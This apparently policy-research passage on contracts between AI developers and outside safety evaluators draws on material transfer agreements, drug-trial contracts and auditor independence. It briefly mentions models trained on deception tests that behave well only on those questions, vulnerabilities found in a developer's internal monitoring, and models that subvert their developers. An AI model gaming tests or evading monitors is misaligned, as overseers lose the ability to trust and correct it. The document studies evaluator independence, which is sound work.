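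Holding back the solutions to 50 problems is a sensible safeguard. It can detect a model that has memorised many answers, but 50 problems are too few to detect a gain of a few points. Suppose a model solves about half of the 250 problems whose answers its developer has seen. Its score on the other 50 would have to be roughly 15 percentage points lower before anyone could be fairly confident that the difference wasn't due to chance. If Epoch had split the 300 problems evenly, a gap of about 11 points would have been enough.

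A misleading score matters more on a safety test than on a mathematics test. A developer that trains a model on an evaluator's tests for deception may teach it to behave well only on those questions. But the developer also has a good reason to want the tests, because it can use them to fix the flaws they reveal. An evaluator could divide its tests in advance, give the developer one part to use for repairs, and keep the other to check whether the repairs worked.

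The evaluator provides the tests, so it can also limit the purposes for which the developer uses them. The most important limit is a written ban on training with the tests the evaluator holds back. The ban has to cover the developer's logs, because the developer's servers receive every question the evaluator puts to the model, even if nobody hands over a list of the questions.

### Letting a second team repeat the test

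To replicate a finding, another team needs the evaluator's method and the same model. The evaluator can supply the method if the contract lets it keep and share its tests. Only the developer can supply the model, and it may have changed or retired that version by the time another team asks for it. The Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement (UBMTA) includes a duty to supply materials to other scientists. An equivalent term for AI models would have the developer promise to preserve the tested version for a stated period and give a second qualified team the same access. Storing a model costs little, but running an old one and supervising more outside researchers costs more, so a developer could reasonably limit the promise to findings that affect a report's main conclusions.

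| Limit | What it guards | How it can block replication | A narrower version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No competing models | The developer's investment | Researchers avoid building detectors or flawed models for study | The ban plus a list of permitted safety research |
| No onward sharing | Trade secrets and dangerous methods | No second team can see the evidence | Sharing among evaluators bound by the same terms |
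| Developer owns the evaluator's tests | Little that confidentiality doesn't already cover | Nobody can run the same test at another company | Evaluator owns them; developer gets a free licence |
| Evaluator deletes transcripts | Secrets, if the evaluator suffers a breach | Nobody can recheck the reading of them | Developer stores them; evaluator keeps hashes and a right to return |
| Developer can't train on withheld tests | The validity of later tests | It doesn't | Already narrow, if in writing |

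Few providers of biological materials go to court over such limits. Bubela, Guebert and Mishra (2015), in *Use and Misuse of Material Transfer Agreements*, searched American, British and European legal databases and found only 24 sets of litigation that involved an MTA. In most of them, the MTA was merely evidence in a larger dispute. They thought this was most likely because institutions lacked the resources to monitor their agreements and the materials were seldom worth much.

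An occasional case can still frighten people. American prosecutors charged a University of Pittsburgh researcher with mail fraud for ordering microbes for a colleague at an unapproved institution, despite a ban on passing them on. The court dismissed the case, partly because the indictment did not allege that either man had known about the ban. AI evaluators have less reason to count on lax enforcement, because an unreleased model is worth far more than most reagents and the developer can see from its own logs how the evaluator has used it.

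## Selection, payment and termination

The developer usually picks the evaluator and covers at least some of the costs. If it is unhappy with the evaluator, it can revoke access or decline to offer another project when the current one ends. An evaluator that wants to keep working therefore has to remain acceptable to the developer before, during and after each project.

### Approving organisations and their staff

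OpenAI must review and approve each Transluce employee who will work in its offices. It can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, since any company would want to know who will use its unreleased models.

The conflict-of-interest ground is the easiest to misuse. Somebody who left OpenAI after a dispute arguably has a conflict, but may also know especially well where to look for problems. Transluce has promised to report when OpenAI refuses access, but its summary of the terms doesn't include a similar promise for when OpenAI rejects staff. A contract could require the developer to give a written reason for each rejection, and let the evaluator report the number of rejections without naming the people.

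The choice of organisation probably matters more than the choice of staff, and it can distort the public record even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose four evaluators examine the same safety argument and only two find it adequate. If the developer renews only those two evaluators' contracts, next year's reports may all be favourable.

### Who pays

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment, free use of its models or both, though some decline it. OpenAI promises that no payment depends on the results. Under such a promise, a harsh report doesn't reduce the assessor's pay, but a company can still hire someone else for the next job.

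Transluce is taking no money for its pilot, although OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and a workspace. METR (2026) also worked under an unpaid agreement when it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, but Anthropic could still review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on the final text.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR refuses cash from developers but accepts tokens, the units in which developers sell use of their models. Gyges values these tokens at millions of dollars. They make METR dependent on developers more for access than for income, because METR can't pay salaries with tokens but would struggle to study the models without them.

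Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a RAND Corporation programme. The charity Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic, funded that programme. Gyges admits having no proof that anyone intended the money for METR. This funding link is weak evidence of influence, but readers of a METR report on Anthropic would reasonably want to know about it.

Anthropic wrote in October 2026 that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A month earlier, it had named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and agreed to fund the work directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.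 Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better, but neither existed yet.

Accenture's revenue is roughly $70 billion a year, so it could survive losing Anthropic as a client much more easily than a small nonprofit could lose its main funder. But its managers may still hesitate to embarrass a company whose product they use so widely. Anthropic's criteria should therefore probably cover commercial ties as well as financial dependence.

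The best evidence on payment comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the experiment assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

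The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. Its findings may also apply less well to AI, because a second team can remeasure a chimney's emissions, while AI evaluators often disagree in good faith about what a test means. Still, the experiment gives good reason to doubt that professional pride is enough to keep auditors honest when the client chooses and pays them.

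Tech Policy Press published a proposal for leading AI companies to pool money in an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring its founding members together to provide the initial money. The fund would stop developers from paying their evaluators directly, but the Gujarat experiment also took away the plants' choice of auditor. If each developer could still choose among the evaluators the fund supported, much of the pressure on evaluators to please developers would remain.

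### Conflicts and cooling-off periods

OpenAI lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols for embedded assessments. A cooling-off period bars someone who has left a job from taking certain others for a time. Charnock and colleagues suggest it as a way to protect intellectual property, since an evaluator who has just read one developer's training records could be very useful to a rival. It can also protect the assessment itself by stopping an evaluator from going to work for the developer they have just assessed. A clause designed only to protect intellectual property would leave the evaluator free to join that developer immediately after finishing the report.

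The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, which Transluce will use, includes a checklist question on whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that this question does not cover people who recently left the developer, recently consulted for it or are considering a job there. One member of METR's team for the November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist could still correctly show that nobody worked for both METR and Anthropic. The journal PNAS asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months.

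A strict ban on former employees would go too far because few people know how to evaluate the most capable models, and many of them learned it at the companies that build them. Former employees should disclose their past employment and perhaps stay off questions about their own former project. A pending job offer is more serious because the developer can still withdraw it. The evaluator should take anyone with a pending offer off the assessment until the talks end.

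An evaluator's ties to a developer's competitors can also create conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. The announcements don't show whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any control. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose a stake that Anthropic still held, but would not bar the work. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI itself considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to stay independent. But a developer that might buy its evaluator can offer it an unusually large reward, so a contract should require both sides to disclose acquisition talks when they begin.

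### Ending a material transfer agreement

The UBMTA, the standard agreement for biological materials, can end in four ways, and what the recipient must do depends on which one applies.

| What ends the agreement | What happens to the recipient's research |
|---|---|
| The material becomes generally available, for example from a catalogue | It can continue, on the least restrictive terms that apply to the material from those other sources |
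| The recipient completes its current research | The recipient stops using the material |
| A date that the parties chose in advance arrives | The recipient stops using the material |
| Either party gives 30 days' written notice | The recipient stops when the notice expires, unless it can ask for more time |

The last row contains the most useful protection. If the provider gives notice of termination without a cause such as an imminent health risk or patent infringement, the recipient may request a postponement of up to a year "to permit completion of research in progress". Under the agreement the provider "will" then postpone, so it must grant the request unless the recipient has breached the agreement.

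Suppose a provider writes on 1 March that it wants its cells back, and the recipient needs another eight months to finish an experiment. Without the postponement, the recipient would have to stop on 31 March instead of finishing in November. The wording doesn't specify who decides how much of the year the recipient needs, and the words "such as" leave room for the provider to claim other causes. But a provider that dislikes an early result can't use the notice clause alone to stop the experiment.

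Only three paragraphs of the UBMTA survive its termination. They deny the recipient any implied patent licence, disclaim warranties and assign liability. The paragraph that protects publication lapses, but this does little harm because the UBMTA imposes no duty of confidentiality. A scientist therefore needs no special permission to publish after the agreement ends.

### When a sponsor stops a trial

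Drug companies have often kept a broader right to stop a trial. Gøtzsche and colleagues studied 44 Danish trial protocols from the 1990s. In 16, the sponsor could see the data as they accumulated, and another 16 let the sponsor stop the trial at any time for any reason. A sponsor with both powers could see that a trial was going badly and end it before the result was clear.

Companies do have honest reasons to stop a trial. They may run out of money, or a better drug may make the product worthless, and it would be odd to make them spend another $50 million studying something they will never sell. But patients have already accepted risks for the sake of knowledge, and a trial that ends early may produce very little of it. The sponsor of CONVINCE, a blood-pressure trial with more than 16,000 patients, closed it two years early for commercial reasons. The investigators still published their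 results, in JAMA in 2003. Strokes, heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths were almost equally common in the two treatment groups (364 and 365), but there were too few to establish that the treatments were equivalent.

*Prevalence, Characteristics, and Publication of Discontinued Randomized Trials* (Kasenda and colleagues, 2014) gives the best picture of what usually happens to the results of stopped trials. Of 1,017 trials that ethics committees had approved in Switzerland, Germany and Canada, about a quarter stopped early. About 55% of the discontinued trials remained unpublished, compared with 34% of the completed ones. The most common reason for stopping was poor recruitment, so these figures are a much better guide to what happens to stopped trials than to how often sponsors stop for business reasons. Stated reasons are also hard to trust, because "business decision" can mean that the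 budget ran out or that the early results looked disappointing.

### What is public about ending an AI contract

OpenAI's published excerpts give no notice period and don't cover publication after termination. Transluce's summary is unusually detailed about access, staff and redactions but doesn't mention early termination. The full contracts may well cover early termination, since most commercial agreements do.

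The UBMTA has no term on publication after termination. That gap would be dangerous in an AI contract, where the duty of confidentiality normally outlasts the work. Under OpenAI's supplier form, the evaluator "retains" the right to publish or OpenAI "licenses back" that right to it. If the licence ended with the contract but the duty of confidentiality continued, an evaluator would have fewer rights after OpenAI dismissed it than before. Under the researcher form, it might have to wait two years to publish.

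If OpenAI ended Transluce's six-week pilot in the fourth week, Transluce would already have read many transcripts and perhaps formed a view of several tests. Its published terms don't settle whether it could report on those tests or tell the public that OpenAI had ended the work. A right to publish that survives termination should cover both. The developer could keep its normal right to redact secrets, with the same deadline as before.

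In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's case on automated research, METR wrote that it would publish a further review if the final version of Anthropic's report contained changes that materially affected METR's opinions. METR evidently expected to be able to publish after its main work was done. Without a right to do so, an evaluator might have to leave an outdated endorsement in place after the developer rewrote the report.

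### Whether revocable access can be a check

Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A bank can't opt out of legally required supervision, but METR's staff know that Anthropic can remove them "if they don't play nice". Gyges would have preferred a contract that gave a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

Gyges considers this the least serious of several objections, and METR's close social ties to AI companies the most serious. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have such ties and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges also doubts that an organisation of about 35 people could keep track of a company with thousands of employees. Even an irrevocable contract would not solve either problem.

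METR's work after Gyges wrote in September 2026 is a fair test of the argument about revocation, and the record is better than that argument would suggest. In May, METR had already published its judgement that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case on automated research. Anthropic did not end the relationship, and by August it was giving METR much broader access, which it extended again in October. METR then published its November assessment, along with a review that found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

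OpenAI behaved similarly. On 22 October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI announced a further METR assessment and said it had preliminarily agreed to another test of its monitors.

So METR has published criticism even though its access can be revoked, and it has so far kept that access. But this was a fairly easy test, because METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in Anthropic's August report was low, and none of the published findings is known to have stopped a launch. The November finding that AI was speeding up research also matched what Anthropic's chief executive had been saying publicly since September. A company finds it much easier to keep an evaluator who confirms its public warnings than one who concludes that its next model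 is unsafe to release.

Gyges also uses "check" to mean something stronger than METR's reports could provide. A bank supervisor can order a bank to stop doing something, whereas METR can only tell people what it found, and Anthropic can redact the evidence. Such reporting is valuable, and METR has shown that it can happen under revocable access. But it can't replace the power to compel, and it is least dependable when a finding would hurt the developer most. Laws could make access permanent, but a contract can at least give the developer more reason not to revoke it.

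### Wanting to be invited back

An evaluator can hold back even if the developer makes no threat. At each stage, they can make a slightly safer choice, such as studying a less sensitive question, accepting a doubtful redaction or writing "limited evidence" instead of "no evidence". They may sincerely believe, perhaps correctly, that protecting the relationship will allow better work next year. This makes the pressure hard to detect, even for the evaluator.

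Transluce's timetable shows how this could happen, though nothing suggests that it has. Its pilot should end in January 2027, and the terms of the broader assessment planned for early that year have not been settled. Transluce may be writing its first public report while it negotiates the access it wants for the second. Widening access in stages is a sensible way to build trust, but it also means that each assessor could lose the wider access it hopes to get.

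A minimum term helps because an evaluator can publish an unwelcome finding early and still have months of access left. A 12-month term would probably cover several model releases. The evaluator has more reason to please the developer as renewal approaches, so the parties could decide on renewal in the sixth month, before anyone has seen the final report. A single long term with no renewal would remove that incentive, but there are few qualified evaluators, and the developer would lose each one just as the evaluator came to know the systems well.

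Allowing termination only for cause would stop a developer from ending the work because it disliked the findings. The contract would have to list the causes, such as a security breach or a deliberate leak, and leave out vague ones such as "loss of confidence". Developers can't wait for a dispute to finish while attackers are using stolen credentials, as attackers did with METR's key in March 2026. The contract could therefore let the developer suspend access at once, but require it to restore access or give a cause in writing within ten working days. Someone outside the team under assessment, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, could then decide whether the cause was genuine.

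Even a well-drafted clause may be hard to enforce. Courts are reluctant to order a company to keep working with someone it no longer wants, and damages for research that did not happen are hard to calculate. Publicity may work better. American listed companies must announce within four business days that they have dismissed their financial auditor, and must disclose recent disagreements with it. An AI contract could similarly require both sides to announce an early ending and let each give its reasons. The evaluator might still lose its access, but the developer could not replace it with a friendlier one without the public knowing.

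Having several evaluators also helps, but only if their work overlaps. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects different assessors to take different parts of a safety case according to their expertise. This makes good use of scarce specialists, but if Apollo Research softened its findings on whether models subvert their developers, other evaluators might not be examining the same evidence. If two teams worked separately on the most important question, each would know that the other might publish what it left out. The developer would have to share secrets with more people and spend more staff time on interviews, so it could reasonably limit the overlap to one or two questions.

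The second team should also be independent of the first. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, finds that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations share funders and move staff among themselves. For instance, one METR board member was previously a founding adviser at Transluce. Such ties are unsurprising in a small field, and this one doesn't show that either organisation defers to the other. Still, the overlap makes a university or a government institute a better choice for the second team than another nonprofit with the same donors.

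An evaluator that works with several developers is also less vulnerable to one of them withdrawing. If one of the four companies had left METR's exercise in early 2026, METR could still have reported on the other three. The terms apparently let a company withdraw secretly, but in the next such exercise the evaluator could name the participants at the start and report any withdrawals.

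## Standard templates and the time spent negotiating

An evaluator that works with several developers depends less on any one of them, but it has to negotiate a contract with each. If twelve evaluators each worked with the same five developers, and every contract was drafted separately, they would need 60 contracts. Biologists faced the same problem on a much larger scale and have been trying to solve it with standard templates for three decades, with mixed results.

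### Signing once

The UBMTA works as a master agreement. An institution signs it once, which commits it to nothing until it wants to send or receive a material. For each transfer, the two institutions complete an implementing letter, a short form that names them, their scientists and the material, and can add an end date or a fee. Signing the letter applies the UBMTA's terms to that transfer, so the institutions don't have to negotiate them again.

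The American government published the terms on 8 March 1995. Institutions must return their copies to the Association of University Technology Managers (AUTM), a professional body for staff who license universities' inventions, according to the signature page in AUTM's *The Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement* (1995). By agreement with the NIH, AUTM keeps the list of signatories and records withdrawals. Bubela and colleagues put the number of signatories at 532 in 2015, mostly in the United States. If every pair had needed its own contract, they would have had to write more than 141,000.

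Many institutions use other agreements even after signing the UBMTA. AUTM's *2011 Material Transfer Agreement Survey Report* (2011) is based on a questionnaire sent to 387 American and Canadian institutions, of which 21% responded. Only 32% said that other non-profits always or frequently proposed the UBMTA when sending them a material, while 71% said that these providers always or frequently proposed their own template. But 51% said that they always or frequently proposed the UBMTA when they were the provider. Perhaps offices that liked the UBMTA were more willing to answer the survey.

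Nielsen and colleagues say that risk-averse institutions adjust the standard wording to guard against unlikely lawsuits or speculative lost profits. A recipient who notices one altered clause then has to check all the others. Most academic institutions still use their own versions, according to *Planning for Shared Innovative Activity*, an essay on how these agreements have evolved.

Addgene is a non-profit that distributes plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. It avoids negotiation by requiring institutions to accept its terms without edits. According to Nielsen and colleagues, its electronic agreements take two days on average.

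The OpenMTA, a later template, responds to a different complaint, that the UBMTA restricts ordinary materials more than anyone needs. Kahl, Molloy and colleagues explain in *Opening options for material transfer* (2018) that they started from the UBMTA's text and dropped its limits on commercial use and on passing materials to others. Like the UBMTA, the OpenMTA has a master agreement and implementing letters. Signatories can still choose stricter terms for a particular material. Kahl and colleagues advise against using the OpenMTA for scarce materials or those under strict biosecurity rules.

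The Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of American federal agencies and research institutions, also publishes a template data transfer and use agreement. It combines standard terms with attachments for particular kinds of data, such as patient records without names.

### Refusals and delays

A scientist waiting for a cell line can't always tell whether the contract is slow or the colleague who has the cells is quietly refusing. A template can speed up the contract but can't make an unwilling colleague share, so how much templates help depends on which problem is more common.

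*View from the bench* (Walsh, Cho and Cohen, 2005) reports a survey answered by 414 biomedical researchers at universities, government laboratories and non-profits, a 40% response rate. Walsh, Cho and Cohen also surveyed another 93 academics working in a heavily patented area, and their longer paper, *Where excludability matters* (2007), uses all 507 responses. Patents barely affected researchers' access to knowledge, but researchers had more trouble getting other people's materials and unpublished data.

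*Real Impediments to Academic Biomedical Research* (Cohen and Walsh, 2008) reports that 19% of recent requests for materials went unfulfilled. At least 8% of respondents had a project delayed because they couldn't get a material in time, compared with about 1% who were waiting on a patent. Each year, one scientist in nine abandoned a project after a request for materials or information failed.

Rivalry and the effort of sharing explained many of the refusals. Scientists were less likely to share if more laboratories competed with theirs, if they received many requests, or if they had a history of commercial activity. Researchers who had to sign a material transfer agreement (MTA) were more likely to receive the material. Cohen and Walsh suggest this is because an unwilling supplier usually doesn't reply, so only a willing one sends a contract. But researchers were less likely to receive the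 material when the MTA required royalties or a review of publications.

The same survey asked researchers to rate possible reasons for not pursuing the last project they had seriously considered but dropped. Lack of funding mattered to 62% and competition to 29%, while 10% cited the terms demanded for a research input. This chilling effect is modest but larger than that of patents, which 3% cited.

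Lei, Juneja and Wright (2009), in *Patents versus patenting*, found more trouble with contracts. In 2005 they wrote to all the listed faculty in departments related to agricultural biology at four American universities and received 85 usable replies, about a quarter of those asked. Getting materials under a material transfer agreement typically took four months from another academic and six from a company. Over five years, 34 respondents reported 97 project delays averaging 8.7 months. Access problems also led researchers to use a less effective tool 20 times, kept them from starting a line of research 14 times and made them abandon a project five times.

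More than half of the respondents said proprietary tools had become harder to access over those five years. Only 6% thought scientific competition had increased, while 45% said academics were using more MTAs. In follow-up interviews about 17 problem cases, Lei and colleagues found only one in which an academic rival had withheld a tool. They judged that access would have been easy in at least ten of the cases if universities and governments had not been protecting their financial interests.

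Scientists may blame administrators too readily, and a rival can use slow paperwork as an excuse. The sample was also small, and the interviews covered only people who had run into trouble. Still, these findings conflict less with the larger survey than they first appear to. Walsh and colleagues mainly explained why requests fail, and rivalry and effort are good reasons for that. Lei and colleagues mainly explained why successful requests take so long, and much of that delay is due to the contracts.

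University offices recall a faster process than scientists do. In AUTM's survey, they estimated that in 2008 they had completed, on average, 92% of incoming agreements with non-profits and 79% of those with companies within three months. Offices may count from when they receive a draft rather than from when the scientist asks for the material, as scientists do. The offices were also busy. A quarter of them handled more than 300 incoming agreements that year, but 78% had no more than two full-time staff for the work.

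Data use agreements have drawn similar complaints about delay, including from Michelle Mello and colleagues in *Science* in 2020. Some of that delay is harder to avoid. Bubela and colleagues point out that agreements covering patients' samples and linked data must respect both privacy law and the patients' consent, which may be limited to research on one disease.

An AI developer that doesn't want an outside evaluation can also ignore the request, and a template won't change that. A template would help when both sides want the evaluation but their lawyers are still exchanging drafts. Speed matters more in AI than in most of biology, because a developer could replace a model while an evaluator spends six months negotiating access to it.

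### Matching the contract to the risk

Bubela and colleagues argue that an agreement should be only as complex as the risks and benefits of the transfer justify. The risks they consider are injury, lawsuits, a lack of proper acknowledgement for the provider, and a third party taking the credit or the profit. These risks are small for most research reagents, so a standard agreement is enough, and some leading North American universities exchange non-hazardous, non-human materials without one. Lawyers can then concentrate on transfers to companies and on materials that may end up in patients or products.

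A transfer can become riskier after the parties sign the agreement. The University of Pennsylvania and St. Jude Children's Research Hospital went to court over an engineered receptor for immune cells. Researchers at Pennsylvania had moved from laboratory work to clinical research, but the agreement's definition of a modified derivative had stayed the same. Bubela and colleagues recommend a term requiring the parties to renegotiate when the use changes in this way.

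This approach suits AI evaluations well because they vary widely in risk. A university that asks a public chatbot questions may need only a page of terms, including a safe harbour. An evaluator that queries an unreleased model through an interface needs rules on confidentiality and publication, but these could be the same for every such project. An embedded assessment needs more rules because the evaluator will see trade secrets and meet staff. The parties could also agree to revisit the terms when an evaluator moves from asking a model questions to giving it tools and an internet connection, because the test can then harm people outside the project.

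Some companies have good reason to want long agreements even at the start of a relationship. According to *Planning for Shared Innovative Activity*, businesses that expect to collaborate often negotiate agreements of six to twelve pages, which may set up joint committees and require several attempts to settle a dispute before anyone sues. Terms such as "good faith" may be hard to enforce, but the parties get used to meeting and consulting the agreement while things are going well. Embedded assessments are more like such a collaboration than like the shipment of a lab mouse, so some of the time evaluators spend negotiating them is probably well spent. A template could standardise publication rights and liability, leaving the parties more time to discuss how they will work together.

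### Common terms for AI evaluations

METR's exercise with four companies in early 2026 suggests that competing developers can accept broadly similar terms, since all four gave up the right to approve the industry-wide report. But METR still had to clear confidential material with each company separately after the contracts were in place.

Charnock and colleagues suggest contractual templates as one way to reduce the burden of embedded assessments. Before an evaluator can begin, the developer may have to vet people, prepare devices and workspaces, and involve its engineering, security and legal staff. Charnock and colleagues expect the burden to be heavier for evaluators, because few organisations can do this work and time spent on one assessment is unavailable for others. They also recommend that each developer appoint a liaison, who could handle many of the practical questions that a contract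 doesn't cover.

The strongest argument for a template is that it could speed up investigations in an emergency. Charnock and colleagues note that an investigation can start sooner if evaluators already have legal agreements and access when something goes wrong. A master agreement could allow this even for evaluators that aren't yet working at the company. After an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, the developer and the evaluator would only need to sign a letter naming the incident, the records and the investigators.

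AEF-1 gives evaluators a shared list of minimum conditions, but it isn't a contract they can sign with a developer. Somebody would still have to turn those conditions into contract terms and specify what happens if a developer breaks them.

### A public contract for testing AI

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published the full text of its *Data Transfer Agreement for Proprietary Software, Proprietary Data, and Non-Proprietary Data*. The agreement covers ARIA, a programme that studies the risks of chatbots by testing their claimed abilities, trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and running trials with ordinary users. The company that submits a chatbot is the provider, and NIST is the recipient. The published text is for reference, and companies sign copies that NIST issues.

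| Subject | UBMTA | NIST's ARIA agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What the recipient gets | A biological material | Credentials for a chatbot that stays on the provider's servers |
| Permitted use | Teaching and academic research | Research on risks and impacts, but not oversight or certification |
| Publication | The agreement must not prevent or delay it | NIST may publish anonymised conversations, scores and analysis |
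| Repeating the work | Provider supplies other scientists if it has enough material | Chatbot must always reset to the same starting state |
| Inventions | Recipient may patent its own | NIST owns those its employees make |
| Afterwards | Recipient returns or destroys the material if asked | NIST deletes the software and credentials within 60 days, but may keep one copy for its records |
| Early ending | 30 days' notice, with a possible extension for the recipient | 30 days' notice; NIST may still use the chatbot's earlier answers |
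| Liability | Mostly the recipient's | Federal law decides what NIST owes |
| Whistleblowing | No term | Federal protections override the agreement |

The publication terms are unusually favourable to the evaluator. The agreement classifies the chatbot's answers as non-proprietary, whereas OpenAI's 2025 excerpts treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. NIST doesn't have to show the provider a draft or get its consent before publishing, and it may share the results with other companies in the programme. The provider may release its own chatbot's answers when the project ends, but not the rest of the recorded conversations.

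The reset requirement also goes further than most of the published AI terms. The chatbot may adapt during a conversation, but it must then return to the same starting state throughout the programme, and it may not learn from one conversation to the next. If a company complies, its chatbot should be the same system on the last day of testing as on the first, which makes the results much easier to compare.

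NIST could probably ask for so much because the companies risked little. The chatbots perform tasks such as "TV Spoilers" and "Meal Planner", and the agreement states several times that the research is exploratory. NIST promises not to use the research for oversight, and gets no access to the provider's computers beyond the chatbot. By contrast, a developer would reasonably refuse to let an evaluator publish every answer from an unreleased model that might help somebody make a weapon.

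The termination clause is weaker than the UBMTA's, because a company that dislikes the early results can leave on 30 days' notice and NIST can't ask for more time. But NIST may keep using the answers it has already collected, so the company can't erase a bad result by leaving. Evaluators of unreleased models could reasonably ask for the same protection, with redactions for dangerous details. They could also copy the whistleblowing clause almost word for word, replacing the federal rules with the laws that apply to them.

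### Who is left out

When every deal is negotiated individually, organisations with lawyers, contacts and earlier contracts have an advantage. Lei and colleagues found a sign of this in biology when they asked scientists to rate, from 1 to 5, how difficult it was to get tools from companies under a material transfer agreement. Those who held or had applied for patents gave an average of 2.7, compared with 3.8 for everyone else. Patenting is probably only part of the reason, since scientists who patent may also know more people in industry, but either explanation suggests that insiders find such deals easier.

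The November 2026 programme at OpenAI fits this pattern, because none of its four assessors is a university. Skill and security may explain this better than contracts do, since few university departments have studied unreleased models or can protect them from theft. But university researchers also normally can't sign for their institution, so a contracts office of one or two people would have to negotiate with a developer's legal department over terms it had never seen. A standard agreement would let the office do that work once, and scientists in other departments could then use the same agreement.

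Standard templates might also help smaller developers. A company that has never hosted an evaluator may have nobody who knows what a reasonable redaction clause looks like, so it could refuse access out of caution.

A template can also exclude people by design. Addgene built its electronic system when the UBMTA was the default standard, so commercial researchers can't directly order most of its plasmids, even though nobody has a specific proprietary interest in many of them. Kahl and colleagues note that a well-funded company can make the DNA from the published sequence, so the restriction mostly hurts small firms. An AI template written around the security arrangements of METR or Apollo Research could similarly exclude a capable academic group that only wanted to test a model through an interface.

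### Fixing good and bad terms in place

Addgene's experience shows that a term can stay in use long after people stop needing it. The UBMTA dates from 1995, and an alternative, the OpenMTA, did not appear until 2018. South Africa adopted a national standard MTA for human biological material, and *South Africa’s new standard material transfer agreement* proposed improvements while the agreement was still new. Once thousands of people have signed a form, anyone who wants to change it has to persuade them all or accept that different versions will be in use.

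The danger is greater in AI because the developer is always the provider. A university that sends a cell line today may need one from someone else next month, so it has reason to accept terms that are fair to both sides. If the largest AI developers wrote the standard contract, they would have little reason to limit their own powers. An approval clause like the one in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts could then become normal, and an evaluator that objected would have to justify an exception.

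But a template can lock in good terms just as firmly. In AUTM's survey, 76% of institutions said that companies at least sometimes tried to forbid publication or require their approval for it. Yet 79% said they rarely or never accepted a term that required the provider's approval or made them adopt its revisions. Most found the issue at least fairly difficult to resolve, but they had a fixed position that other institutions shared. A small evaluator that is alone in refusing a veto over publication may lose the work. If all twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum refused it in a standard contract, a developer would have far fewer other evaluators to choose from.

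Addgene's terms take two days partly because nobody can change them, but this also means nobody can fix the parts that no longer make sense. The best compromise is probably a small set of fixed templates for different levels of risk, with the details of each project in a letter. The letter could add rights for the evaluator but not remove any, so a university lawyer could sign without looking for hidden exceptions. Evaluators and developers should write the templates together, preferably with a public body that has no stake in any one model.

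The templates should also expire. All contracts on NIST's form end on 1 February 2027 at the latest, so NIST can revise the terms for every participant at once. AI evaluators could set a common expiry date every year or two and publish what they had learned from disputes in the meantime. By then they would know, for example, whether developers had met their deadlines for redactions.

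## Rules from journals, funders and governments that override a contract

A template binds only the organisations that sign it. A third party that controls something they need can change the terms without either side's consent. A journal can refuse to print a study, and a funder can attach conditions to its grants. A legislature can impose duties that apply regardless of the contract, as whistleblower laws already override some confidentiality clauses.

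Rules that override a contract help the weaker party most. NIH (1998), a working group's report on access to research tools, describes how companies that supplied materials to American biologists sometimes wanted to own whatever the recipients discovered with them. But the Bayh-Dole Act, which governs inventions made with federal money, generally bars a university from signing away discoveries from a federally funded project. The university's negotiator can refuse the demand because agreeing would break the law, without having to persuade the company that it is unfair. The company also can't get a better answer from another university with the same funding.

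### Editors who refused to publish

In September 2001 the editors of about a dozen medical journals, including JAMA, the Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine, jointly announced that they would not review or publish studies whose conditions gave the sponsor sole control of the data or let it withhold publication. Many of them would also ask the responsible author to sign a statement that they had seen the data and controlled the decision to publish.

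The rule is most effective while the parties are negotiating. A drug company usually wants its trial published in a leading journal, because doctors trust those journals. If the contract contains a veto like the one Betty Dong accepted, the author can't honestly sign the editors' statement. Neither side knows the result yet, so the university's lawyer can argue that a veto would endanger the publication the company wants.

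The rule is much weaker once the results are known. A company whose drug has failed may not want an article at all, so it loses nothing if a journal refuses to publish one. Editors also normally see the manuscript but not the contract, so they depend on the author to describe the contract accurately.

There is little evidence that contracts changed. Schulman and colleagues reported in 2002 that American medical schools' trial agreements routinely fell short of the editors' standards, but they surveyed the schools within months of the announcement, too soon for the rule to have had much effect. The Danish trial protocols are a better test, and their constraints on publication were much the same in 2004 as in the mid-1990s.

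Later evidence is more encouraging. In 2018 the BMJ published a survey by Rasmussen and colleagues of academics who had led industry-funded trials published in leading journals. About 4% of respondents said the funder had delayed publication, and 11% reported disagreements with the funder. But only 80 of the 200 academics replied, and all 200 had published their trials.

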